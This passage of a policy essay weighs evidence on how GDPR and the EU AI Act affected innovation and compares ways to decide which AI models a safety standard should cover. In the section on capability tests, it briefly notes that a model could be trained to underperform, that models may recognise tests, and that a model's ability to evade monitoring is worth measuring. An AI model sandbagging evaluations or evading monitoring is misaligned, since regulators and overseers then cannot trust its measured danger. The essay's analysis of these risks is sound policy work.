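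The most important difference is who gets hurt. A patient who receives a stent takes the risk hoping to benefit, and Peltzman's criticism of the FDA is strong because the agency's caution can deny patients something they would have chosen. The studies of drugs and devices count benefits and harms to patients, so they can't show how much delay would be justified to protect people who never used the product. A regulator also couldn't measure the risk to these people in an ordinary trial, because they can't individually volunteer for it. It would have to rely on simulated attacks before release and reports of real incidents afterwards.

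## What have Europe's data and AI rules done to innovation?

Europe's data protection law probably discouraged some new apps and some American investment in European start-ups, and it moved research slightly towards less risky projects. Most of the measured effects are small, and several faded. Nobody can yet say how the EU AI Act has affected innovation, because studies so far mostly measure the reaction to its announcement.

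The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. Unlike the FDA's rules for drugs and devices, it lets firms sell without prior approval. But a firm that handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent. It must also state its purpose in advance and limit the data to what that purpose requires. Regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law covers companies anywhere that serve people in the EU, so researchers have struggled to find firms it didn't affect.

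### Fewer new apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps leaving the store each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 as GDPR took effect. Around a third of all apps left within three quarters, though they accounted for only about 3 percent of usage.

The 47 percent drop in new apps after the law matters more. Total usage of newly launched apps also fell, by 45 percent relative to the number of Android users. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, the law would have deterred mainly the weak ones, and total usage would have stayed about the same. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from privacy. Privacy did improve somewhat, as the share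 of new apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts, fell from about 50 to 44 percent, partly continuing an earlier trend.

The study has no unaffected comparison group. In the year after the law, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of those from six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues infer that the law reached far beyond Europe. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers a simpler explanation: Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store worldwide that year, for the first time on such a scale. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps after the law, roughly the same share as before.

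The purge is a good reason to distrust the figure for exits, but it can't explain why the number of new apps also fell by half on Apple's store. However, entry on both stores started falling in 2017, so developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been filling up. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers in 2019 and found that one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This suggests that the law did reduce the number of new apps, though probably by well under half. The survey may understate the effect because it missed people who gave up or never started.

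### Less American money

The best evidence on funding comes from *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), which uses a triple-difference design. This design adds a second comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose that after the law, deals in data-heavy industries grow 12 percentage points more slowly than other deals in Europe, but only 2 points more slowly in the United States. The estimated effect would be the 10-point difference. This removes the effects of anything that hit all European industries equally, or data-heavy industries equally on both sides of the Atlantic.

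A study using data from 2014 to 2019 found that, in the European industries most exposed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), funding rounds with American investors but no EU investors saw a relative fall of 19.2 percent.

*Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by NBER, the American economics research organisation that published the paper, gives results from an earlier version. Relative to deals in the United States, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent and the amount invested by 13 percent, or about $1.6 billion a year. Ventures raising money for the first time lost more than those that had raised it before. EU investors did not significantly cut their own investment.

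American investors also became more likely to join deals that a European partner led, so some of the missing American-only rounds may have gone ahead with a European lead instead. Their withdrawal eased over time.

### A brief gain for Google and Facebook

Besides any advantage in spreading fixed costs, large firms may gain from a privacy law if customers trust them to comply. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tested this on the suppliers that websites use for advertising, hosting and measuring their audiences. They visited more than 27,000 websites repeatedly during 2018, posing as a user in France, and recorded which suppliers' systems each site contacted.

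One week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers than just before. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared overall. But in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, sites still used 6 percent fewer suppliers and concentration was 6 percent higher.

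This study also lacked a clean control group. Its short-run result is still convincing, because three-quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline and few other causes would fit that timing. The recovery is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade, so a return to the old level might hide a lasting loss compared with the trend. Regulators also issued no fines over these practices until the end of 2020, so websites may have learned that they could ignore parts of the law.

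### Different products and different AI

One German study gives fairly clear evidence that the GDPR shifted innovation slightly from radical products toward incremental ones. *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation* (Blind, Niebel and Rammer, 2023) used a national survey from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said data protection rules had affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers said they had not. In the affected firms, the share of sales from incremental products, which are new to the firm but already on the market, rose by 1.8 percentage points. The share from radical products, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9 points. Total innovation did not change significantly.

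Blind and his co-authors think the law made firms reorganise their data, which revealed ways to improve existing products but left fewer resources for new ones. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the evidence, suggest instead that firms may have altered products to comply and reported the altered versions as innovations, though customers would pay nothing extra for them. This would explain why even firms that said the law obstructed innovation reported higher sales of incremental products. The comparison also depends on managers' judgement of whether the law affected them, and a manager whose radical product failed might be quick to blame the law.

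AI research shifted in a similar way. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) used patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021 to compare applicants more and less exposed to EU markets, before and after the law. The more exposed applicants moved away from data-hungry deep learning and towards data-saving AI, such as methods that use artificial data or reuse what a model learned on another task.

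Martin and von Grafenstein found a small shift, with data-saving patents rising by 1.6 percent and data-intensive ones falling by 1.5 percent. Total AI patenting by EU firms fell by about 1 percent, and established companies strengthened their position. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation* (Rydfors, 2025), a student thesis at Lund University, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant change in the amount or type of AI patenting. With only five countries, it could easily have missed shifts this small.

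The GDPR also redirected innovation towards privacy, as the theory predicts, by creating demand for software that tracks consent and maps where a company keeps personal data. Several start-ups selling this software became worth more than $1 billion. But Martin and von Grafenstein note that American firms came to dominate the market, partly because Europe's was fragmented.

### The case that Europe's rules did no harm

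In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper published in July 2026, Tomić and Dragičević dispute the idea that European regulation suppresses innovation. They examined the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Green Deal, a package of climate policies announced in 2019. They counted applications to the European Patent Office in the technology each one targeted, and compared growth in the EU with growth elsewhere.

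| Package | Technology | EU | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Computer security and encryption | +23% | +47% | +40% |
| Green Deal | Climate technology | +20% | +3% | +25% |
| AI Act | Core AI methods | +98% | +79% | +102% |

European patenting grew in all three cases. It grew faster than America's in two of them, but more slowly than the rest of the world's in every one, although Tomić and Dragičević write that the EU did not lag behind its comparators. Growth alone can't show that a rule did no harm, since patenting might have grown faster without it.

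The GDPR result reverses if one counts only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. On that measure, EU patents grew by 71 percent and American ones by 44 percent. Tomić and Dragičević treat these patents as higher quality and conclude that the law mainly discouraged low-value patents. But the measure also selects for work across borders, because it can include a team spread over France, Germany and the Netherlands but not one spread over three American states. EU patents may therefore have grown faster because Europeans collaborated more, not because their inventions improved.

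The AI comparison sets the average for 2016 to 2020 against 2021 alone, the year the Commission proposed the Act, when no company yet had duties under it. Europe also started from a low base. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), an analysis of AI patents from 2010 to 2023, finds that China leads in number and the United States in influence, while Europe has a limited share.

Tomić and Dragičević also built a "synthetic" EU, a mix of other countries whose patenting had closely matched Europe's before the GDPR. Afterwards, the real EU's share of patents in privacy technology was 4.6 percentage points lower than the synthetic one's. To see whether this could be chance, they repeated the exercise for eleven other countries as if each had passed the law. The EU's result ranked third of twelve, which gives a p-value of 3/12, or 0.25. Even first place would have given 1/12, or 0.083, so this test could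 not have reached the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

### Where the 2 percent comes from

Tomić and Dragičević estimate that regulation explains 1.7 percent of the gap between the EU and the United States in research and development (R&D) spending as a share of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.0 to +9.7 percent. They used data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023 and examined six factors that might explain the gap. Fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries and public research spending each explain between a third and a half of it. The six shares add up to about 155 percent because the factors overlap, so no single share precisely measures how much of the gap a factor explains.

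The measure of regulation is an OECD index of how far a country's rules restrict product markets in general. It does not measure the GDPR or the AI Act, so the 2 percent is weak evidence about the effect of either law. The calculation also counts venture capital separately, as 12 percent of the gap. If the GDPR drove away American investors, as Jin and colleagues found, that damage would count under venture capital instead of regulation.

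A simpler comparison in the same paper is more persuasive. The R&D gap widened gradually, from 0.82 percent of GDP in 2005 to 1.40 percent in 2023, and did not widen faster when any of the three packages arrived. This is reasonable evidence that none of them severely damaged European research as a whole.

Tomić and Dragičević also caution that the climate technology and AI packages, which had favourable results, both came with large public investment, including a €1 trillion plan for the Green Deal, and that the data can't separate the effects of the money from those of the rules. The GDPR had no such funding and had the least favourable result of the three.

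### How both sets of findings can hold

A law can noticeably harm some firms but barely affect a continent's total research spending. The EU's GDP was roughly $16 trillion when the GDPR took effect, so the $1.6 billion of lost American investment was about 0.01 percent of GDP. Even if start-ups would have spent all of it on research, the loss would explain less than 1 percent of the R&D gap.

The GDPR also appears to have raised the cost of data much more than firms' total costs. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. They estimate that the GDPR acted like a 20 percent increase in the cost of data but raised total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.5 percent. Martin and von Grafenstein reject the 20 percent figure because the law restricts computing with personal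 data as well as storing it. They also object that the largest cuts in data storage were among manufacturers, which probably depend less on personal data than software firms do. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) compared firms with more and less business in Europe. Their results also suggest a modest cost, as technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent while their sales held up.

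The studies also measure different things. Few small apps lead to a patent, and patent data can't include start-ups that never form. Encryption is a type of innovation the GDPR should have encouraged, so growth in encryption patents is better evidence of a change in the direction of innovation than in its overall rate.

Martin and von Grafenstein expected their review to find modest effects but concluded that the harm to innovation was significant. They admit that most of the measured effects are small, but most of the data end around 2021, and surveys suggest the burden may have grown since. In 2019, 14 percent of German firms told the digital-industry association Bitkom that the GDPR had stopped an innovation project in the past year. At least 56 percent have said so every year since 2020. Firms have some reason to exaggerate to their own lobby group, and a survey can't show how much the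 lost projects were worth. The evidence seems most consistent with a modest loss of innovation that falls mainly on young, data-heavy firms.

### The first studies of the AI Act

The early evidence on the AI Act is much weaker. The estimate for start-ups comes from a student thesis that used a database of more than 55,000 AI companies founded between 2005 and 2023. It found that the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021.

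In health care, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, compared approvals of AI medical devices, patent filings and venture funding before and after the Act was announced. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, though one of their data sources showed a difference between EU and non-EU averages. Their data cover only six years, and medical devices take years to develop and approve, so many of those approved after 2021 must have been in development before the announcement.

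The main difficulty with the start-up result is that AI investment was booming, and the boom was much bigger in America. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), 34 percent of the €1.33 trillion in US venture capital between 2020 and 2025 went into AI, or about €450 billion. In Europe, the share was 18 percent of €252 billion, or about €45 billion.

Suppose the EU and the United States each start with 1,000 new AI companies a year. A boom raises the American number to 1,500 and would have raised the European number to 1,200, but the announcement deters 50 founders, so the EU reaches 1,150. Difference-in-differences subtracts the American increase of 500 from the European increase of 150 and gives −350. This is seven times the true effect of −50, because the method counts Europe's weaker boom as an effect of the announcement.

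The April 2021 date is also a problem because founders could have reacted earlier, to the Commission's 2018 AI strategy or its 2020 policy paper on regulating AI. Tomić and Dragičević found that European AI patenting followed the build-up of such documents more closely than the proposal itself. The proposal also lacked the duties for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later, so neither the start-up data nor the 2021 patent figures can show how developers responded to the rules that now apply to frontier models.

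A better test would use Jin and colleagues' method to compare start-ups building AI for uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, with AI start-ups it barely affects. Researchers could make this comparison in both Europe and the United States. The boom would then distort the result only if it changed the gap between the two groups differently in Europe than in the United States.

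### What privacy law can teach about safety floors

The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which nearly every firm handles. Blind and colleagues doubt that any firm in Germany escapes it, whereas frontier AI rules bind only a few developers. The losses among small app makers and new ventures are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a minimum safety standard with a high threshold. They would be a better guide to a rule that covered every business using AI.

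A limit on an input also leads to different inventions than a safety floor would. Firms facing the GDPR looked for ways to use less personal data. A developer facing a safety floor could use as much data and computing power as it liked, provided the model was safe enough, so it would have more reason to invent safeguards. The SAFE AI provision that would let officials limit inputs to AI development is the closest match to the GDPR among current American proposals.

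Europe's experience with vague data rules probably does apply to AI safety standards. Six years after the GDPR took effect, almost 80 percent of German companies had not fully implemented it, and about as many called legal uncertainty a key challenge. Martin would respond by lowering the law's requirements, while von Grafenstein would mostly keep them and make them clearer. The EU is considering a proposal to confirm that AI developers can train models on personal data without everyone's consent if they have a "legitimate interest". CERRE, a Brussels think tank, supports the proposal in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) and says doubt on this point has hindered European AI development. A safety law that told developers to keep risk "acceptable" without defining it could cause similar hesitation.

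Fines based on worldwide revenue may also make companies with few EU customers more cautious. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more suppliers than websites with a large share, possibly because they risked a global penalty for a few customers. The AI Act's fines are also based on worldwide revenue. If a developer earned only 1 percent of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of 3 percent would equal three years of its European sales. The developer might reasonably decide to release its models in Europe late, or not at all.

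## Which models and firms should an AI standard cover?

The GDPR applies to almost every business, but lawmakers have aimed AI safety standards at the few developers whose models could do the most damage. To single them out, a law needs a threshold, and any threshold gives firms just below it a reason to stay there. No measure works well on its own. The best design probably uses easy-to-apply measures to decide which models to screen, and a test of dangerous abilities to decide which ones must meet the full standard. The standard should also cover the developer of the underlying model because, in theory, a weak standard that covers only the companies adapting that model can make the final product less safe.

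### What French firms did at 50 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) studied how this threshold affected patenting at 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007.

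The share of firms with patents rose steadily with size, dipped among firms with just under 50 employees, and then rose more slowly among larger firms. About three times as many firms had 40 to 45 employees as had 50 to 55. To test whether the 50-employee threshold was responsible, Aghion and colleagues looked at exporters whose foreign markets grew. These exporters generally patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those with 45 to 49 employees. They seem to have passed up opportunities that would have taken them over the threshold.

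The study estimates that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.6 percent tax on profits. Suppose a firm with 49 employees makes a profit of €1 million a year, and a small invention would raise that profit by 2 percent but require a fiftieth employee. The firm would then earn €1.02 million minus 2.6 percent, or about €993,000, so it does better without the invention. An invention that raised profit by 8 percent would leave it with about €1,052,000, which makes hiring the fiftieth employee worthwhile.

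The patents fit this reasoning. Incremental patents accounted for the drop in patenting among firms with fewer than 50 employees, while the number of patents in the most-cited 10 percent barely fell. The threshold therefore slowed innovation and shifted it away from incremental inventions. The GDPR appears to have shifted innovation in Germany toward them.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduced innovation in France by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from about 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The estimate ranges from 2.9 to 9.2 percent, depending on how readily research spending turns into inventions. About 80 percent of the loss came from firms innovating less at a given size, mostly because the rules reduced the reward for growing. A more gradual threshold might remove the cluster of firms below 50 employees, but most of that loss would remain.

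A fast-growing AI developer has less reason to stay below a revenue threshold to avoid regulation. Take a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold for California's main duties, and a 20 percent profit margin. The American Enterprise Institute's highest estimate for complying with New York's original bill was $562,000 in the first year. The developer would need another $2.8 million in yearly revenue to cover that cost, which would take three days if its revenue doubled every year. But if a binding safety standard cost $50 million a year, the developer would need another $250 million, which would take seven months. Avoidance is therefore a bigger concern for a binding safety standard than for the disclosure laws now in force.

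### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Cost to measure | How a developer could avoid it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | Train a small model on a large one's outputs, or build on another company's model | Misses more capable models as training becomes more efficient |
| Tested capability | High if the threshold is strict | Test badly, or train the model to fail | Tests wear out, and more models cross the line |
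| Developer's revenue or research spending | Very low | Split the company or move work to a partner | Covers more firms as the industry grows |
| Distance from the best model | Moderate | Keep the best model secret | Moves automatically, but exempts models that are still dangerous |
| Perplexity, or how well a model predicts text | Low | Worsen the score without weakening the model | The same score comes to mean more ability |

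### Training compute

Developers can estimate training compute by counting about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 in the American state laws.

But a fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which is below even the EU's threshold.

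Some frontier models may already fall below the American thresholds. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and often far less. The statement appears in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The figure is for single training runs, but California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it may still cover some of these models.

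McCandlish added that people often overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. Outsiders' counts of models above 10^25 or 10^26 operations are therefore unreliable unless developers publish their figures.

Efficient training saves money whatever the threshold is, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic was avoiding the law. No developer is clearly known to have kept a model below a compute threshold to escape regulation. Such avoidance would also be hard to prove, because only a few developers train frontier models. Aghion and colleagues could see firms clustering below 50 employees because they had records for many thousands of firms.

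A developer could stay below a compute threshold by using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for internal use, then sells a small model trained on its outputs with only 5 × 10^24 operations. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but its own training compute is far below both thresholds. A regulator could count the large model's compute toward the small model's total. That rule would be harder to enforce if the small model's developer were a competitor that had collected the outputs through ordinary paid access.

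Open-weight models raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a start-up trains it further with another 2 × 10^25, taking the total above the 10^26 threshold. If the law counts the total, the start-up becomes a frontier developer after doing less than a fifth of the training. If it counts each company's work separately, neither company has to meet the standard.

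### Tested capability

Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring the danger itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one test for biological weapons. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

These trials become expensive when the threshold is strict, because smaller effects take more participants to detect. If 10 percent of novices succeed without the model, testers need about 20 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 50 percent, at the usual level of statistical significance. They need nearly 700 in each group to detect a rise to 15 percent.

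A developer also has a reason to want a low score, because it means fewer duties. The developer could test the model without the tools a real attacker would use, or train it to do badly on the tested tasks. Outside evaluators would make this harder, though they would still face models that recognise tests.

Fixed tests also become less useful for identifying frontier models as AI improves. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. A threshold of 85 percent would have picked out a frontier model in 2023 but many ordinary ones two years later.

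If the law uses a test of dangerous abilities to decide which models it covers, it may be right for it to cover more models every year, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is no safer when ten others can too. But the regulator's workload could grow sooner than lawmakers expect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's capability index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. If progress doubled in speed after lawmakers set a threshold, models they expected in four years would arrive in two.

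### The developer's size

A company's revenue and research spending are already in its accounts, so measuring them takes almost no extra work. A law based on these figures would cover Anthropic's models however efficiently the company trained them, and would also cover a large developer's distilled models.

The main weakness of covering only firms above a certain size is that a small company can have a dangerous model, which it might have built cheaply from someone else's open weights. A large company could also move risky work to a partner, unless the law counted related companies together. And a threshold set at a fixed dollar amount covers more firms as the industry grows, including some whose models pose little danger.

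### Distance from the frontier

A law could instead cover any model close to the best one available. The threshold would rise automatically, and the number of covered developers would probably stay small.

If a law covers only models close to the frontier, a model can fall out of coverage without becoming any safer. Suppose the best score on a capability index rises 15 points a year, and the law covers models within 10 points of the best. A model at the frontier today would drop out after eight months, even though it could help an attacker just as much as before. Defenders might have better models by then, which could be enough to protect against some cyberattacks. Better models would probably help less against a biological weapon, since people would still have to make and distribute a vaccine.

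The regulator would also need to know where the frontier is. Anthropic's figures included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A law based only on public models would miss the November model. If the law instead measured distance from that model, Fable 5.2 would look further behind and might be exempt.

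### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested another measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts unfamiliar text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of text. Developers usually use its logarithm, which they also call pretraining loss. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

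log-perplexity = −(1/N)·Σ log pᵢ.

A lower number means better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent, and the model at 0.76 gave it about 47 percent.

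Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up. The same measurement could be used to cap development, as these limits would, or to decide when safety duties begin, as the triggers in current laws do.

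Developers already calculate perplexity, so measuring it adds little work. It should also remain useful for longer than compute, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model gets a better perplexity score even if it uses no more operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

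Comparing companies is harder. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code. Anthropic also uses its own code, so outsiders can compare the two companies' trends but not their scores. Testing both on the same text would make their scores comparable, though a developer that wanted a worse score could leave similar text out of its training data.

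Anthropic's reply, by Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but objects to using perplexity alone as a limit. The main problem is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing well. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
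|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. As reinforcement learning improves, models with the same loss become more capable, so the same limit would allow increasingly capable models.

凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises two further objections. Developers could change their training methods so that the score got worse but the model didn't, with almost no downside. A limit on pretraining would also lead them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic says it has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the safety rule would redirect research towards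 a more dangerous method.

Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures address the gap in the table, but they bring back the cost and gaming problems of capability tests. The objections to perplexity are strong if it is the only limit but much weaker if it is one of several measures, which is roughly what Mowshowitz recommends.

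### Combining the triggers

A developer can avoid California's main duties by staying below either the compute threshold or the revenue threshold. A law that applied to anyone above either threshold would be harder to avoid, but it would also cover large companies with harmless models.

That would matter less if crossing the first threshold only triggered a cheap screening test, such as the $20,000 one in the earlier example. Developers of harmless models would then pay little beyond the test, so they would have little reason to stay below the threshold. Developers would still have a reason to make their models underperform on the test, so someone else should run it.

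### How a weak standard can make AI less safe

Compute thresholds mostly apply to companies that build general-purpose models. Many products come from other companies that adapt those models, and lawmakers could regulate either group or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this choice by modeling a game between a generalist, which builds the general model, and a specialist, which adapts it. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a specialist whose app writes clinical notes.

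The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The generalist then invests in safety and performance, the specialist adds to them, and the two share the revenue.

In the simplest case, each unit of safety in the final product brings in 1 of revenue, the firms split the revenue equally, and a firm that adds x units of safety pays x². Let g be the safety the generalist provides and s the total after the specialist's work. Their profits from safety are

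generalist: s/2 − g²

specialist: s/2 − (s − g)².

Each firm adds safety until adding more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25 units, so final safety is 0.5. Each firm earns 0.1875 from safety and another 0.1875 from performance, which works the same way.

Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's final product to have at least 0.4 units of safety, which is less than the 0.5 it already has. The generalist can then provide no safety, knowing that the specialist must reach 0.4 alone. Final safety falls to 0.4, and the generalist's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. Without the rule, providing no safety would have reduced that profit to 0.125, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

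Solving the same equations for other rules gives these results, with profits from performance included:

| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.7 for the specialist | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.538 | 0.048 |
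| 0.5 for the generalist | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A standard that applies only to the specialist reduces safety when it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, no firm changes its behavior, and above it, final safety rises, though the specialist does all the safety work. In PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, Laufer says the generalist can "offload the safety burden onto the downstream specialist". The generalist could, for example, cut back on outside safety audits.

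This result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this general type, some weak standard for the specialist will backfire whenever each firm would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A standard that covers both firms can also backfire. With minimum levels of 0.1 for the generalist and 0.45 for the specialist, final safety would still fall to 0.45. But a standard for the generalist alone never backfires in the model.

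### Why both firms can gain

In the last row of the table, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by about 17 percent. Without a standard, each firm pays the full cost of the safety it adds but gets only half the resulting revenue, so both add too little.

The firms can't easily solve this by agreeing to do more. Once the generalist has built the model, the specialist earns most by adding its usual 0.25, and the generalist knows this in advance. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each does better by breaking the agreement. A binding standard for both firms lets each rely on the other to do more.

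This reason for a safety standard differs from those in Shavell's work. It requires only that two firms share the revenue from safety and can't make a credible promise to each other, so it applies even without an uninsured accident or an injured third party.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that buyers pay for safety. If they value it only a fifth as much as performance, the range in which a specialist-only standard backfires shrinks to between 0.075 and 0.10. The standards in the last row, which benefited both firms before, then cut each firm's profit by about 80 percent. If buyers pay nothing for safety, neither firm provides any without a standard, so a weak standard can't make things worse.

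The result therefore applies best to harms that customers notice, such as an error in a patient's notes, and applies much less to harms that fall on outsiders. The case for a standard that protects outsiders depends on the harm it prevents, and firms will probably lose money by complying.

The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety perfectly and punish any shortfall. It treats safety as a single quantity that a specialist can always increase to make up for whatever the generalist leaves out. That seems realistic when the safety work is filtering medical advice, but it is less realistic when the work is removing dangerous knowledge from an AI model, which a small company may have no practical way to do. If the specialist can't meet its standard, it leaves the market and the generalist loses a customer, so the generalist has more reason to do the safety work itself.

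Adaptation can also reduce safety, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. A company that fine-tunes a model to perform better may weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to, especially if it has the weights.

### Would bargaining prevent it?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), which models several competing specialists, finds that minimum standards do not backfire as long as every firm stays in the market.

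The difference seems to come from how the provider gets paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms negotiate their shares of revenue before anyone invests, and weak standards still backfire. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with each specialist. If it has skimped on safety, the specialists face higher costs and won't pay as much.

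Suppose five specialists must each spend $1 million to meet a standard, and the provider could do the same work for all of them for $2 million. If the provider can recover half of their $5 million in savings through higher fees, it collects $2.5 million, which covers its cost, so it does the work. If it can recover only 30 percent, it would collect $1.5 million, so it leaves the work to the specialists, even though doing it would have saved the industry $3 million. Bargaining can therefore keep a standard from backfiring but still leave the provider investing too little.

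Competition among specialists, by contrast, leads each to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help it take sales from rivals. But the paper finds that adding competitors can also reduce total safety investment, because it lowers each firm's profit and so its return on safety work.

Neither model has been compared with what AI companies spend. Laufer's fixed split seems closer to the position of a small company that pays a posted price for access, while a bank or hospital chain can negotiate. Both main models include only one provider. If specialists could easily switch to a safer AI model, a provider that cut back on safety would risk losing them, which should make a standard less likely to backfire.

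The American state laws regulate the developers of frontier models, so they avoid the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues warn about. The EU regulates both model developers and the firms that use their models, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect first. The danger would be greater if a government exempted frontier developers and set rules for hospitals or banks that only required existing practice.

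Open-weight models fit this framework poorly. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from the specialists' products. In Laufer's economic model, a generalist with no share of the revenue provides no safety. A minimum standard for the original model would then do more good, but it couldn't guarantee a safe product, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

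## How do safety requirements change a race between AI developers?

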